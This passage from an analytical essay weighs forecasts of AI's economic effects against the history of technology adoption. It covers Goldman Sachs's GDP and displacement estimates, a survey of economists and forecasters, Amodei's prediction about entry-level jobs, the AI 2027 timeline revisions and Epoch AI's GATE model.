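
Penn Wharton's forecast of user numbers, by contrast, already looks low. It assumes, based on historical patterns, that 40 to 50 per cent of workers will use AI by the end of the first decade. Four years after ChatGPT's release, 39 per cent of employed Americans use generative AI for work in a given week. Forecasts of rapid growth in users therefore need little discounting, but economic forecasts that rely on them should be discounted heavily, because AI still assists with only about 6 per cent of working hours.

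### Growth forecasts that already allow for delay

Goldman Sachs expects AI to start measurably affecting American GDP in 2027. The bank forecast an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth that year, rising to 0.4 points in 2034 (Advisor Perspectives, October 2023). The economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani based this on an estimate that AI could eventually automate about 25 per cent of work tasks in rich countries. They thought widespread adoption over ten years could raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year, or about 15 per cent in total.

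Briggs and Kodnani made their GDP forecast much smaller because Goldman's ordinary forecasts already included some technological progress and because underlying productivity growth was slowing. They also chose a late start date because the gains from electric motors and personal computers had come more than a decade after the inventions, once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. Reducing their forecast because of the history of electricity would therefore count the same delay twice.

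By Goldman's rule, 2027 may still be a little early. About 25 per cent of American businesses use AI, up from 18 per cent about a year ago. If that growth continues on a logistic curve and every business eventually adopts AI, the share will reach half in about 2029. The date could be sooner, because the rule counts only affected businesses and some firms may never have much use for AI.

The 15 per cent gain is more doubtful than the date. If it all came from a quarter of tasks, AI would have to cut the cost of those tasks by roughly 60 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent in Acemoglu's estimate. Better models could save that much, but the history of electric motors can't show that they will.

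Economists as a group are also cautious. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The table gives their median forecasts of annual American GDP growth, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance.

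| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

When economists explained why such capable AI would add so little growth, they most often said it would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had. That is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt the technology. If slow adoption only delayed AI's effects, growth should be much higher in the late 2040s than in the years to 2030, but the economists forecast little difference.

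Other causes account for some of this. The economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They expected total factor productivity growth to rise from 1.2 per cent a year in the first period to 1.5 per cent in the second. But on the whole they seem to expect AI's effects to be smaller and later than enthusiasts do, and the slow spread of electricity supports only the expectation of delay.

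Karger and colleagues found that much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects remained when everyone assumed the same capabilities. This contradicts Cunningham's argument that the disagreement comes mainly from different expectations of what AI will be able to do. Evidence about adoption therefore bears directly on the main dispute.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and people willing to spend that long on the subject may not be typical. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but they couldn't adjust for interest in AI.

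### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The five years end in May 2030. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that AI improves much faster than earlier technologies did, and that it covers so many kinds of mental work that people who lose one office job may find AI doing the next one too.

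Amodei's unemployment forecast would require job losses from AI to accelerate sharply. From a starting rate of 5 per cent, even the bottom of his range means about 8 million more people out of work by May 2030, or roughly 200,000 a month. Goldman's estimate of AI's net effect in June 2026 was a loss of 11,000 jobs a month, so the pace would have to rise almost twentyfold. American unemployment did climb from 5 to 10 per cent in less than two years after 2007, but the cause was a financial crisis, not a new technology.

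There is also little sign of such a change yet. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in unemployment caused by AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record.

The history counts less against the forecast about entry-level jobs. Cotton planters replaced hired pickers quickly, and an employer can reduce its junior staff by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations has already fallen by 13 per cent relative to other occupations, though this is far less than the half that was forecast and its cause is disputed.

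Goldman predicts fewer job losses, spread over a longer period. In October 2026, Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers over the whole transition (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). An August 2025 estimate assumed the same 15 per cent productivity gain but put the figure at 6 to 7 per cent. In June 2026, Briggs described the 9 per cent as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", but the October note called them displaced.

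If 9 per cent of workers are displaced evenly over ten years and each takes six months to find another job, the unemployment rate is only about 0.45 points higher during the transition. Goldman has estimated a rise of about half a point, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. Amodei's forecast requires people to lose their jobs much faster or stay out of work much longer.

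Briggs expects the losses to come mostly in recessions. The share of Americans doing routine work, such as clerks and machine operators, fell sharply in four downturns between the early 1980s and 2020. It held steady in between and never returned to its earlier level. He also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in them fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years. A recession that raised unemployment by 3 points would therefore cut employment in such an occupation by about 12 per cent.

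Other Goldman economists had made the same argument in October 2025, before anyone knew how 2026 would turn out, so it wasn't invented to explain why the layoffs people feared that year didn't happen. But it rests on only four recessions and can't be tested until the next one. If it is right, occupations that use AI heavily will then shrink more than others and stay smaller during the recovery.

### "Whole classes of jobs"

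Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. A prediction with no date or list of jobs can hardly turn out wrong, because some kinds of work are always disappearing. Switchboard operating did, for example, although AT&T took decades to replace its operators.

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, most economists expected fewer keyboard clerks, machine operators and assemblers in 2030 than in 2025, and more care workers and health professionals. But their median forecast had white-collar jobs as a whole rising from 20.4 per cent of the labour force in 2025 to 22 per cent in 2050. Superforecasters expected a fall to 16 per cent by 2050 if AI progress was rapid, which would still leave tens of millions of people in such jobs.

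A profession is most likely to disappear if it consists mainly of one task that a machine can do almost completely. Switchboard operators' work came close to fitting this description, but radiologists' work doesn't. Narayanan says people are spending less time on the central task of their work and more on checking and supervision.

Amodei has since made a similar point, that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 per cent. But a worker who does only a tenth of the old job can produce ten times as much, so employment stays the same only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, 70 per cent of the jobs disappear. Demand for passenger travel did grow enormously once trains made it cheap, but there is no general rule that demand grows enough to save the jobs.

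### A transformed economy within a decade

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Income per person in Britain roughly doubled between 1760 and 1870. Doubling it in ten years would take growth of about 7 per cent a year. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would take over coding and then AI research, so that each generation of models would speed up work on the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

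Their dates have since moved in both directions. One update pushed autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and put superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* made Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers earlier again, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

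The latest and most dramatic revision is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). It forecast that AI systems better at research than any human team would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which puts the company five months ahead of the scenario. Several simple extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such an acceleration by November. They couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. It may now be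 wrong in the other direction, particularly if the acceleration at Anthropic was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning.

The history of technology doesn't help choose between 2027 and 2034 for any of these milestones, but it is relevant to what happens after they are reached. Once an AI could automate all white-collar work, firms would still have to give it access to their records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and build enough data centres to run it. AI could speed up much of this work, so the delay might be much shorter than it was for electricity. But anyone who forecasts transformation within a few years has to explain how each of these steps would become fast, as well as when AI will be capable of the work.

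The model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) produces some of the most extreme figures. In the model, investment in chips makes AI more capable and pays for more "digital workers", whose output pays for more chips. Annual world economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 per cent. The model's default settings give growth of 23 per cent in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper.

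Epoch AI explains the speed mainly by the value of automating work. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that replaced them could capture much of that. In the model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was therefore $25 trillion. Actual spending was far lower. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest $667 billion in 2026, 62 per cent more than the year before. That implies they invested about $410 billion in 2025, roughly a sixtieth of the model's figure.

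Part of the gap arises because the model has a single planner who chooses the investments that are best for a typical household, whereas real investors don't know whether automation will work or who will profit from it. The model also assumes that AI can replace people in any task without extra equipment such as robots. The history of complementary investment counts heavily against that assumption, and Epoch AI itself calls some of the results unrealistic.

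Treating 23 per cent as a failed prediction would still be unfair, because Epoch AI states that the model's results are not its own forecasts. Ege Erdil, the paper's lead author, has also said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years. The model is useful for seeing how the feedback between investment and automation might work, but not for predicting when that might happen.

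### What slow adoption can't rule out

Forecasts of AI capability differ widely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Karger and colleagues cite, the median date for AI to outperform people at all tasks was 2047, about twenty years later than the *AI 2027* group's most likely date. The history of tractors, motors and telephones gives no reason to prefer the later date. The record of past AI forecasts would be a better guide, and many recent ones have underestimated progress.

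Slow adoption is also no reason to lower forecasts of harms that need only a few users. The United States made four atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the number of people who used them is a poor measure of their importance. An AI system that could help a small group design a dangerous virus or break into a power company's computers could do serious harm even if most offices had barely started using it.

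Slow adoption could even make such harms worse. An attacker needs one working tool and one weak target, while defenders have to repair thousands of systems, many of them old. If AI finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, and 90 per cent of them fix it within a month, an attacker still has 1,000 targets. The history helps estimate how long old software will stay in service, but a long service life is a reason for more concern.

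### Small gains so far

Sceptics often point out that AI has produced little measurable benefit. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* that the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the largest technology companies. The political writer Richard Hanania makes a similar argument from world economic growth, which slowed from 3.2 per cent a year between 2010 and 2019 to 2.9 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Lichtenberg's report on the missing layoff wave.

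These are good replies to anyone who says AI has already transformed the economy. They are weak evidence about its eventual effect, because small early gains are normal for important technologies as well as for failures. Steam was worth only about 0.2 per cent of British GDP in 1800, and someone who dismissed it for that reason would have failed to foresee how important it became over the next seventy years.

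Small early gains are weak evidence that a technology won't be transformative. Suppose 95 per cent of transformative technologies and 99 per cent of all others show small gains after four years. By Bayes' rule, seeing small gains from AI would then lower the chance that it is transformative from 10 per cent to only about 9.6 per cent. The early figures therefore don't contradict Goldman, which still expects an eventual productivity gain of about 15 per cent, even though its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, thought AI had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025.

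The evidence will become stronger as use grows. If use continues on its recent path, AI will assist with a quarter of American working hours in about 2033, a year before Goldman expects it to be adding 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. If productivity has still not improved by then, even at the firms that use AI most, it will be much harder to blame the delay on slow adoption.
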